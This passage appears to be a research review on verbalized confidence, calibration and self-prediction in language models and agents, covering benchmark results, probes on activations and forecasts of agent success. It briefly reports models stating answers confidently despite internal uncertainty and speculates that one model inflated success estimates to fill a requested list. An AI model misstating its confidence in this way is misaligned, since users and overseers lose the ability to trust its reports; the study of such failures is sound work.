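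A model's stated confidence may also be somebody else's commitment. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, as a company does when it publishes an automated reply under its own name. If a hospital shows its patients a model's diagnosis with "90% confident" beside it, the commitment may be the hospital's, and patients can sanction a hospital. But the hospital can only commit to the number responsibly if it knows how often such diagnoses are right, so its commitment has to be based on the model's self-prediction or on someone else's record.

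Even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that models assert nothing, the commitment reading can still be a standard for how models should behave. If a model said "90%" but didn't act on it, its stated confidence would be a poor guide to its behaviour, whether or not anyone could hold the model responsible.

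## Asking models for a number and checking it against their accuracy

Most evidence about verbalized confidence comes from one experimental design. A researcher gives a model questions with known answers, asks it to state its confidence in each answer, grades the answers, and compares the stated confidence with the share of answers that are correct. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 questions from subject experts, works this way. The tested model is prompted for an answer and a confidence score, and a second language model compares the answer with the key.

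This design scores the number as a self-prediction, even if it expresses a commitment. The grades show only whether each answer was right, so they don't measure the model's commitment to it. Pres and colleagues call calibration "a form of introspective self-description" and note that the model cannot compute the correct value by itself, because it needs an outside source to determine which of its answers are right.

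*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a setup in which a model states its confidence after its reasoning and answer, so the number can depend on both.

### From chat models to reasoning models

Two papers from 2023 shaped later work. Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback could state probabilities that were better calibrated than estimates from repeated samples of their answers. Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence levels models stated were too high, mostly between 80% and 100%.

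The stated number may have done well in the first comparison partly because training had worsened the measure it was compared with. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Training them to follow instructions and please human raters worsens their calibration, even when it makes them more accurate.

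Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon et al., 2025) reported that this makes the models' stated confidence more accurate. Reasoning might help because it gives a model the chance to try a second method and lower its number if the answers differ.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee calibration, however. When Scale tested OpenAI's reasoning models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, o1 stated an average confidence of 93% and got 8.0% of the questions right. o3-mini stated 96% and got 13.4% right, while o3 stated 55% and got 20.3% right. All three models reason before answering, so reasoning alone can't explain why o3 was so much better calibrated.

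More reasoning doesn't steadily improve calibration either. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science, includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of reasoning effort. As the effort rose, a verifier accepted 12.1%, then 15.6%, then 18.1% of the model's proofs. The calibration error fell from 11.7 points to 4.3, then rose to 10.8.

### How the measurement changes the result

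Researchers have disagreed for years about whether a model's stated number or its token probabilities make the better confidence score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that much of the disagreement could come from how researchers measure the token probabilities. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured the answer's token probabilities.

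In one condition, the answer followed the bare question. In another, it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability. The average token score for the same answers rose from 0.149 in the first condition to 0.732 in the second. Its AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change of context reordered the answers as well as raising their average score. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both conditions, which was above the token score's AUROC after the bare question but below it after the original prompt.

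Changing the context moved the difference in calibration error between the two scores by 0.287 on average, nearly as large as the average difference of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 combinations, it reversed which score was better calibrated, by a margin too large for noise to explain. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. Telling the model to give a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to erase the stated number's advantage in AUROC.

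Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence by supplying an answer and having the model write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the model gave the standard form of a right answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed. It gave a right answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs it gave both the same number.

The spelling result counts against the commitment reading for these models. If "90%" were a stance on who wrote a book, it should be the same for an author's pen name and real name. The models may have been more confident in the wording they would have used themselves, since the standard form matched their own correct answers 77% of the time and the alternative only 18%. A forecast of being marked right could also differ between the two names, because a strict grader might reject the less familiar one,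 but the models probably weren't predicting a grader's decision.

### Frontier models in 2026

Developers seldom publish calibration figures for their best models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included some. Most current figures therefore come from outside researchers and benchmark operators.

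The table compares some results from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The error is a root-mean-square (RMS) version of expected calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 |
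| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 |
| Most accurate model on the leaderboard, November 2026 | 54.8 | 39 |

Calibration errors above 80 points were normal when the benchmark appeared, and they have become rare among the leading models. But accuracy has more than doubled since o3 without a matching fall in calibration error. Models with similar accuracy can also have very different calibration errors. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, the second most accurate model has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy and an error of 51 points.

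These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are in ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only questions that several leading models had already failed or, for multiple-choice questions, had answered no better than chance. Dorst's point about test-makers who select hard questions applies here.

On other tasks the errors are smaller. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence. In the easier condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. When the experimenters buried the evidence, the model's confidence fell below 90% on only five answers, four of which were wrong. Another 22 wrong answers stayed in the top band, with nothing to distinguish them from the 96 right ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable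 5 spread its answers more widely over the confidence scale.

The best recent results come from labelling texts for social science research. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. A specialised classifier had an error of 0.157, and the 16 other language models in the comparison had larger errors.

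A model can have a low error without distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones. On *TCSAlgBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 had errors of 1.7 to 2.5 points, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so stating 2% confidence in every proof would have done as well. According to the benchmark's documentation, these figures do not show that the model can identify its rare successes.

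### Forecasting success on open problems

The clearest recent test of pure self-prediction comes from mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two sessions, and state its probability of success for each (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). A proof and a counterexample would count equally as success, so the model could give a high probability without any view on whether the conjecture was true, and the number could only be a forecast of its own performance.

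The researchers removed 13 entries because someone had already solved the problem or its statement was faulty. The model then worked on the other 87 until 1 September. Its forecast chance of success had averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

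The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems it had rated at 50–59%, and 3 of the 8 it had rated at 80–89%. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems could have chosen those rated 75% or higher and got four of the nine solutions. However, several of the problems shared a proof strategy, so fewer than nine independent successes support this ranking.

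The model's choice of problems doesn't excuse its error in the way that the selection of questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* might, because the model chose them by its own forecasts, before anyone knew the outcomes. Calibration applies to each level of confidence separately, so a calibrated forecaster stays calibrated on any cases she picks by her forecasts. A better excuse is that the request ruled out any number below 50%. A model that had set out to supply 100 problems may have raised some of its estimates rather than return a shorter list.

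### Matching the world and matching the model

A stated confidence can be judged by its calibration or by its faithfulness, which is how well it matches the model's internal uncertainty. Research on verbalized confidence often conflates the two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a stated number depends both on whether the model knows it is uncertain and on whether it reports that uncertainty accurately.

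A model can meet either standard without the other. Suppose it has learned that 90% of its film answers are right, so it writes "90%" after all of them. It is calibrated on films, but if it would name Fincher in only 60 of 100 samples, the number doesn't reflect its uncertainty about that question. Another model might name Fincher in 95 of 100 samples and say "95%", which is faithful but badly calibrated if the model is right on only 70% of such questions.

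Claude Opus 5 did well at labelling texts, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a failure of faithfulness: "a surprising number of cases" in which it confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, its accuracy was 11% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

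*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both standards in the same 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer from a fixed list and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The study compared this rating with the probability the model had given to the chosen option.

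The two measures correlated fairly well when averaged over whole tasks, at 0.48. For individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, so each measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. This very weak question-level correlation is the one that matters to a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Models trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher correlation than base models, though the difference could have been chance. The training may therefore have left their stated confidence at least as faithful as before, but it made calibration clearly worse, with an average error of 0.287 against 0.191 for base models.

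Zhang and colleagues describe the stated number as a "lossy channel" between the model's internal confidence and the user. If a model writes 9 or 10 whether its internal probability is 0.6 or 0.99, the user can't tell the two cases apart. Models that used more of the scale preserved more of the order of their internal confidence across answers, but their stated numbers also tended to be further from the internal ones.

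Stated confidence can be useful even though it loses some information. The researchers drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised accuracy to 78.3%.

All these results depend on how researchers measure internal confidence. This is a serious worry for free-text answers, because the shifts Kim and Kang found mean that a model could look faithful or unfaithful depending on the prompt used to read its token probabilities. The worry is smaller for Zhang and colleagues' main result. In Kim and Kang's multiple-choice tests, changing the context changed the difference in AUROC by only 0.043 on average and never reversed its direction. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that asking for a confidence score made little difference to the option probabilities.

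A stated confidence can also be faithful without being a commitment. A faithful "60%" describes a state of the model, as a descriptivist would expect, but the model may still abandon its answer as soon as a user expresses doubt.

### Hedging words

Models express confidence in phrases like "I think" and "it is likely" far more often than in numbers. Studies such as MetaFaith (2025) compared how decisive a model's wording sounds to people with how consistent its answers are, and found that the two often don't match. Even so, a model might use "perhaps" in its own way, and a user who learned its habits could still rely on the word.

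Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They asked each question several more times and measured the model's internal confidence in a given sentence as the share of new responses that did not contradict it. They then averaged this share over the sentences that contained a particular phrase. If the average for sentences with "I think" was 80%, they took "I think" to mean 80% confidence for that model on that set.

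Within one set of questions, the phrases kept their meanings fairly well. The average internal confidence for a phrase predicted the internal confidence of new sentences to within 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. Across sets, the error grew to 12 to 29 points, and for GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. Someone who had learned how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "probably" on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence on another.

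The phrases also differed little in internal confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave nearly the same internal confidence to all of its hedges. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between sets was 0.88 when Liu and Cohan counted unhedged sentences as a category and 0.27 when they left them out. A reader can therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it picks.

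In most models, the internal confidence behind a given phrase also rose with the model's accuracy on the question set. When a model said "I think", its answers were steadier on easy questions than on hard ones. A hedge may mark an answer as doubtful compared with the model's other answers in the set, in which case the same phrase doesn't correspond to the same probability across topics.

### Confidence as a habit of language

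People often write phrases like "90% sure", and a model could learn when people use them without learning to assess its own answers. Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2023 that overconfident models might be imitating how people express confidence. Later experiments are consistent with this, but none traces a stated number back to particular training texts.

Some models state nearly the same confidence even when their accuracy changes. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2-VL, to identify food in photographs and damaged the photographs in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. In very dark pictures, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87. Its token probabilities barely fell in those pictures either, so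 the model had little internal doubt to report.

Irrelevant text also changes the number a model gives. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or unrelated remarks before the question, and all three raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. Telling the model to base its number on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference. When the example scores in a prompt were all the same, the models' own scores tended to bunch together.

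Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite their earlier finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Who gave the answer should not affect a stance on the question, but it could affect a self-prediction if the model had reason to think itself more reliable than the user. A habit of sounding sure in the assistant's role would produce the same difference.

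Imitation can't fully explain stated confidence, which often ranks right answers above wrong ones better than chance. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the AUROC was 0.702, so the numbers carried some information about correctness. That information could still come from the question alone, if models have learned that people sound less sure about obscure subjects.

### What an answer key cannot settle

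Good calibration is consistent with both commitment and self-prediction, since either could produce the same scores. Claude Opus 5 may have reached its low error on text labelling by assessing each text and forming a view it would defend. It may equally have learned how often a model like it gets such labels right and reported that rate.

Researchers can go slightly beyond comparing confidence with accuracy by checking whether a model's answer fits its stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave verdicts that were more consistent with their stated confidence than their predecessors' verdicts were with theirs. This makes it less likely that the numbers are unconnected to the verdicts, but a model whose verdict and number agree can still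 change both when a user objects.

Poor calibration is just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra put one conjecture about minimal surfaces at 90%, then got stuck on a set of inequalities it could not prove. This result is consistent with three explanations. The model may have misunderstood the mathematics and judged its argument to be nearly complete. It may have identified exactly which step was missing but overestimated its ability to supply it. Or its internal estimate may have been much lower, and it may have written 90% because the prompt asked for problems it could probably solve. The first error calls for better mathematics, the second for a record of the model's past attempts, and the third for a different way of asking.

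## Training models to predict which questions they can answer

A model can learn from graded examples of its own answers to predict which questions it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2022 on language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. Much of the later work on self-prediction builds on their experiments.

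### Judging a proposed answer

They began with P(True), asking a model whether an answer it had just given was true or false. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. Answers the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

The model judged short answers better when the prompt also listed five of its own attempts. For the third president of the United States, the list might contain James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and Thomas Jefferson twice, and the model would then judge "James Monroe". The list shows the model how much its answers vary, which it can't tell when it sees only one answer.

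The models could not reliably tell their own words from anyone else's, so P(True) was a judgment about an answer, regardless of who had given it. Kadavath and colleagues therefore call P(True) a question about the world, whereas they write that P(IK) is "really a question about the model", because different models know different things.

### How P(IK) training works

To train P(IK), the researchers took trivia questions from TriviaQA, sampled 30 answers to each at temperature 1, and graded them. If 20 answers were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data. They then added an extra output, called a value head, which gives a single probability at the last token of the question, with no answer in the input. They trained the whole network to fit this probability to the labels.

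The training penalty for a prediction p is −log p when the label is "I know" and −log(1 − p) when it is "I don't know". This question has 20 "I know" labels and 10 "I don't know" labels, so the total penalty is −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = 20/30. The best prediction is therefore the model's success rate on the question.

P(IK) isn't verbalized confidence, because the model doesn't write the number. The researchers also tried training models to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in words. They set this aside when early experiments showed no major gain from putting examples in the prompt.

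The table gives results for the largest model. One version was trained only on trivia, and the other on the first four tasks in the table. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
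| LAMBADA (missing words in stories) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated. On unfamiliar tasks, it ranked questions better than chance, but its probabilities were often badly off. The version trained on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, which training on arithmetic cut to 0.042. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would give. Training on more tasks didn't fully solve the problem, since it turned underconfidence on GSM8K into overconfidence.

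This is a practical form of the reference class problem. A model can learn which features make a question hard for it and use them to judge other kinds of questions, but its success rate on trivia questions with those features may not match its success rate on stories that share them.

P(IK) also changed when relevant information was added to the prompt, although the training questions had included none. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On GSM8K, longer hints generally raised P(IK), correct hints raised it more than faulty ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

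### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

An article containing the answer makes a question easier for anybody, so the rodeo example doesn't show that P(IK) is specific to the model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be learning how hard questions are in general. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. Each learned P(IK) from its own graded answers.

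The informative questions are those that only one model answered correctly. On 650 questions that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On 826 questions that only B got right, A's average was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. Each model's average was therefore about 0.06 higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right. General difficulty can't explain this difference, but it is small given that exactly one model was right on each question.

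*LLMs Encode Their Failures* separates difficulty for people from difficulty for the model more directly. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty scores based on secondary-school students' results. They trained probes on the model's internal activations from before it starts its answer. Probes are small classifiers or regressions that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's success rate.

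The models' activations therefore contained clearer information about which questions people find hard than about which ones the models would get wrong. But probes trained on a model's own results predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, so the activations also contained some information specific to that model.

The forecasts got worse when a model reasoned for longer. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on a set of mathematics tests rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76, recovering most of the loss. Some decline is expected, because a forecast made before the reasoning starts cannot account for a mistake the model detects partway through.

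### Probes that predict success before an answer

Later researchers have mostly trained a probe on the model's activations instead of retraining the model. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple probe on six open models. They averaged each model's activations separately over the trivia questions it answered correctly and those it answered wrongly, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The further a new question's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

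On trivia, this score had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, while the models' stated chances of success reached only 0.50 to 0.64. The models' activations held information about whether they would answer correctly that was largely missing from their stated confidence. Llama 3.3 70B did better with its stated confidence on simple arithmetic. When a model replied "I don't know", its activations also tended to lie at the low end of the direction, which suggests that the direction is related to the decision to abstain.

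The researchers also trained an outside classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, with no access to the model being predicted. On trivia, this classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe did better on new factual topics, such as which country a city is in, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the outside classifier. Neither predicted success on GSM8K well.

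Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from the transfer to new topics that the activations contain a real signal of the model's competence. But a text summary is a weak baseline. Another language model's activations might have transferred just as well, because that model would also distinguish famous cities from obscure ones.

Other studies differ on how much activations add. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting from activations whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for predicting from prompt length, which is a weak baseline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding activations to prompt features improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

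*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason to expect this. A model decides whether to refuse or make something up, so its activations must contain whatever produces that decision. But correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent". If so, a model's activations could predict what it will commit to better than they predict whether it will be right.

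### Whether another model can predict equally well

A model may have no advantage over an outside observer in predicting its own performance, just as a teacher who has marked a pupil's work for a year may predict the pupil's exam results better than the pupil can. Researchers say that a model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The standard test trains the model and an outside observer on the same record of the model's successes and failures, then compares their predictions.

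Kadavath and colleagues ran an early version of this test by training A and B on each other's records. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects. The table shows the AUROC when the predictor saw only the question.

| Model whose success is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
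|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.863 | 0.863 (B) |
| Model B | 0.872 | 0.846 (A) |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama3-70B) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama3.1-8B) |

Self-prediction has an average advantage of about 0.01 across the table. Each model serves once as insider and once as outsider, so the average doesn't just reflect which model is better at predicting. The advantage is too small to matter much in practice and could be noise.

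Xiao and colleagues instead emphasise that Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's results with 78.2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "right" would have done equally well. The AUROC figures are more informative, since that strategy would score only 0.5.

When the predictor was also given Llama's answer, Qwen was clearly better, with 84.4% accuracy against Llama's 80.7%. Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly, so it can detect more of Llama's errors. P(True) concerns facts about the world, so a better-informed model has an advantage in predicting it, even over the model that gave the answer.

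Training on other models' graded answers can also help. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, including its own, and another only on its own. The copy trained on all eight better predicted which questions Qwen3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It also predicted Llama3-70B's successes with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own untrained P(True). Its calibration worsened when it moved from MMLU to trivia, much as P(IK)'s had in 2022, but a correction based on 5% of the new data reversed most of the decline.

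#### A small advantage on factual questions

Tests like these could miss some self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of similar size succeed or fail together on 75–80% of questions. If Llama fails a question, Qwen will probably fail it too, so a probe on Llama's activations can predict well whether Qwen will succeed without any information about Qwen.

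They therefore trained probes on the activations of several models and tested them on questions where the two models being compared had different results. For factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's did. The advantage was statistically significant but small, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on two of the three factual datasets. It was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it came from memory retrieval. There was no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on what a particular model remembers.

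This is the best evidence here that a model's activations contain private information about its success. However, a probe on Llama learns to treat signs of Llama's success as signs of Qwen's, which is always wrong on these questions. The result therefore exaggerates how much worse a probe on another model would do on ordinary questions, where Llama's success usually predicts Qwen's.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use when it makes a prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. Earlier experiments of this kind had mixed results.

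### A reader of the reasoning trace

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, an outsider has much more information for judging whether the answer is correct. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56 when it answered without reasoning, and about 0.80 when it first reasoned for a few hundred tokens. Longer reasoning improved the stated confidence even on factual questions, where it did not improve the answers.

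They then gave the reasoning, without the final answer or stated confidence, to GPT-4o-mini, which listed every answer DeepSeek had considered and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to settle on each. If the reasoning about Charles Babbage's birthplace switched between Cambridge and London, the probabilities would be spread out, and the researchers used this spread as a measure of uncertainty. With the longest reasoning, this measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence.

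Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to consult, and that the stated number may just summarise the alternatives in its reasoning. The result does show that a reader could replace the stated number without much loss. But the reader's scores and the stated numbers had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked the same answers differently. DeepSeek could have been using information the reader lacked, while the reader made better use of the text.

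The poor result without reasoning doesn't show that the information was absent either. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the same version of DeepSeek and found a direction in its activations that predicted, before the model had written anything, whether it would answer questions about cities correctly. The direction had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.577 for the model's stated confidence. The model seems to lack a way to express that signal in its stated confidence.

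Visible text and internal activations may also contain more of the same information than either comparison suggests. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared them after a model had written 48 tokens but had not yet given an answer. The model's activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a simple classifier that used the words in the text. A language model trained to predict correctness from the same text did better than the simple classifier, and the activations had no clear advantage over it across questions.

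### If an outsider predicts equally well

These results are consistent with the self-prediction reading. "I am right 70% of the time on questions like this" is a claim about the model, and its accuracy doesn't depend on who makes it. Similarly, a patient can state their own risk of a heart attack even if a doctor knows that risk better.

They do weaken a common reason for asking the model how sure it is. We ask people this partly because they can notice things about their memory that we can't observe, such as a name being on the tip of the tongue. If a model has little information of this kind, or can't report what it has, its forecasts deserve only as much trust as their accuracy in tests warrants. Someone who has the model's graded answers may get better forecasts by training a separate predictor on them. In an ordinary conversation, the model's stated number may be the only forecast available,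 which makes it convenient but no more trustworthy for coming from the model itself.

The forecast may describe the question's difficulty rather than the model's ability. It does if the number would stay the same whichever model was answering, even when the sentence begins with "I". To support the self-prediction reading, the number should change when the model's abilities change and the question stays the same. The comparison of A and B passed this test by about six points, but those values came from a specially trained output, so the result doesn't show that ordinary stated confidence would pass.

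The commitment reading doesn't depend on privileged access in the same way. Someone else may predict better than you whether you will keep a promise, but they can't make the promise for you. Similarly, an outside predictor can give a user an estimate of how often a model is right, but that estimate doesn't determine which answers the model will defend or act on.

### Forecasting success on long tasks

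Models now often work as agents, taking long series of actions such as reading files, editing code and running tests. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends P(IK) to this setting as P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". The researchers gave 100 software tasks to GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success, based only on what the researchers showed it.

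| Model | Tasks solved | Mean forecast after seeing the solution | AUROC before work began | AUROC after seeing the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished solution didn't help. Forecasts made in advance ranked the tasks slightly better, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, an agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the task required knowing an exact setting name. After reading a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

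GPT and Claude also became less confident as they worked, but their forecasts did not become more informative. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell further on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but for GPT, a statistical correction based on graded results reduced calibration error much further, to 0.01 compared with 0.30. Such a correction can fix the average forecast, but with an AUROC of 0.58, the forecasts still barely distinguish success from failure.

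More recent models are still overconfident on command-line tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

As with single answers, an agent can score well at predicting failure by tracking how hard its tasks are, without noticing when a particular attempt is going wrong. Mixing forecasts from different stages of a task can mislead in a similar way. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore separates the agent's ability to foresee how an attempt will turn out from the effects of task difficulty and progress through the task.

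Agents could in principle improve their forecasts by learning from their own results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline each contract or accept it, earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half, and told it the result of every contract it accepted.

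After eight contracts, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%. The models' choices were roughly rational given those forecasts, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. Its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion.

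## Second-order calibration

Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads may know that the coin is fair, or may know that it is heavily biased but not which way. If half the biased coins favour heads, her forecasts are calibrated in both cases, because about half the coins land heads. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that a calibrated forecast can be far from the true probability for every individual coin. The coin's randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, and the forecaster's ignorance of its bias is epistemic uncertainty.

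### A forecast with a mean and a variance

A second-order predictor gives two numbers for each input. The mean m is an ordinary probability, and the variance σ² measures how widely the true probability may vary around m. Let f be the true probability for an input, such as 0.5 for a fair coin. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, group together all the inputs that get the same m and σ². The predictor is calibrated if two conditions hold in every group:

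average of f = m

average of f² = m² + σ²

The first condition is ordinary calibration. If it holds, the second requires f to have variance σ² within the group. For a group of fair coins, f² is always 0.25, so σ² should be 0. If half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, f² averages 0.5, so σ² should be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Someone who reports a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0 for these trick coins meets the first condition but not the second.

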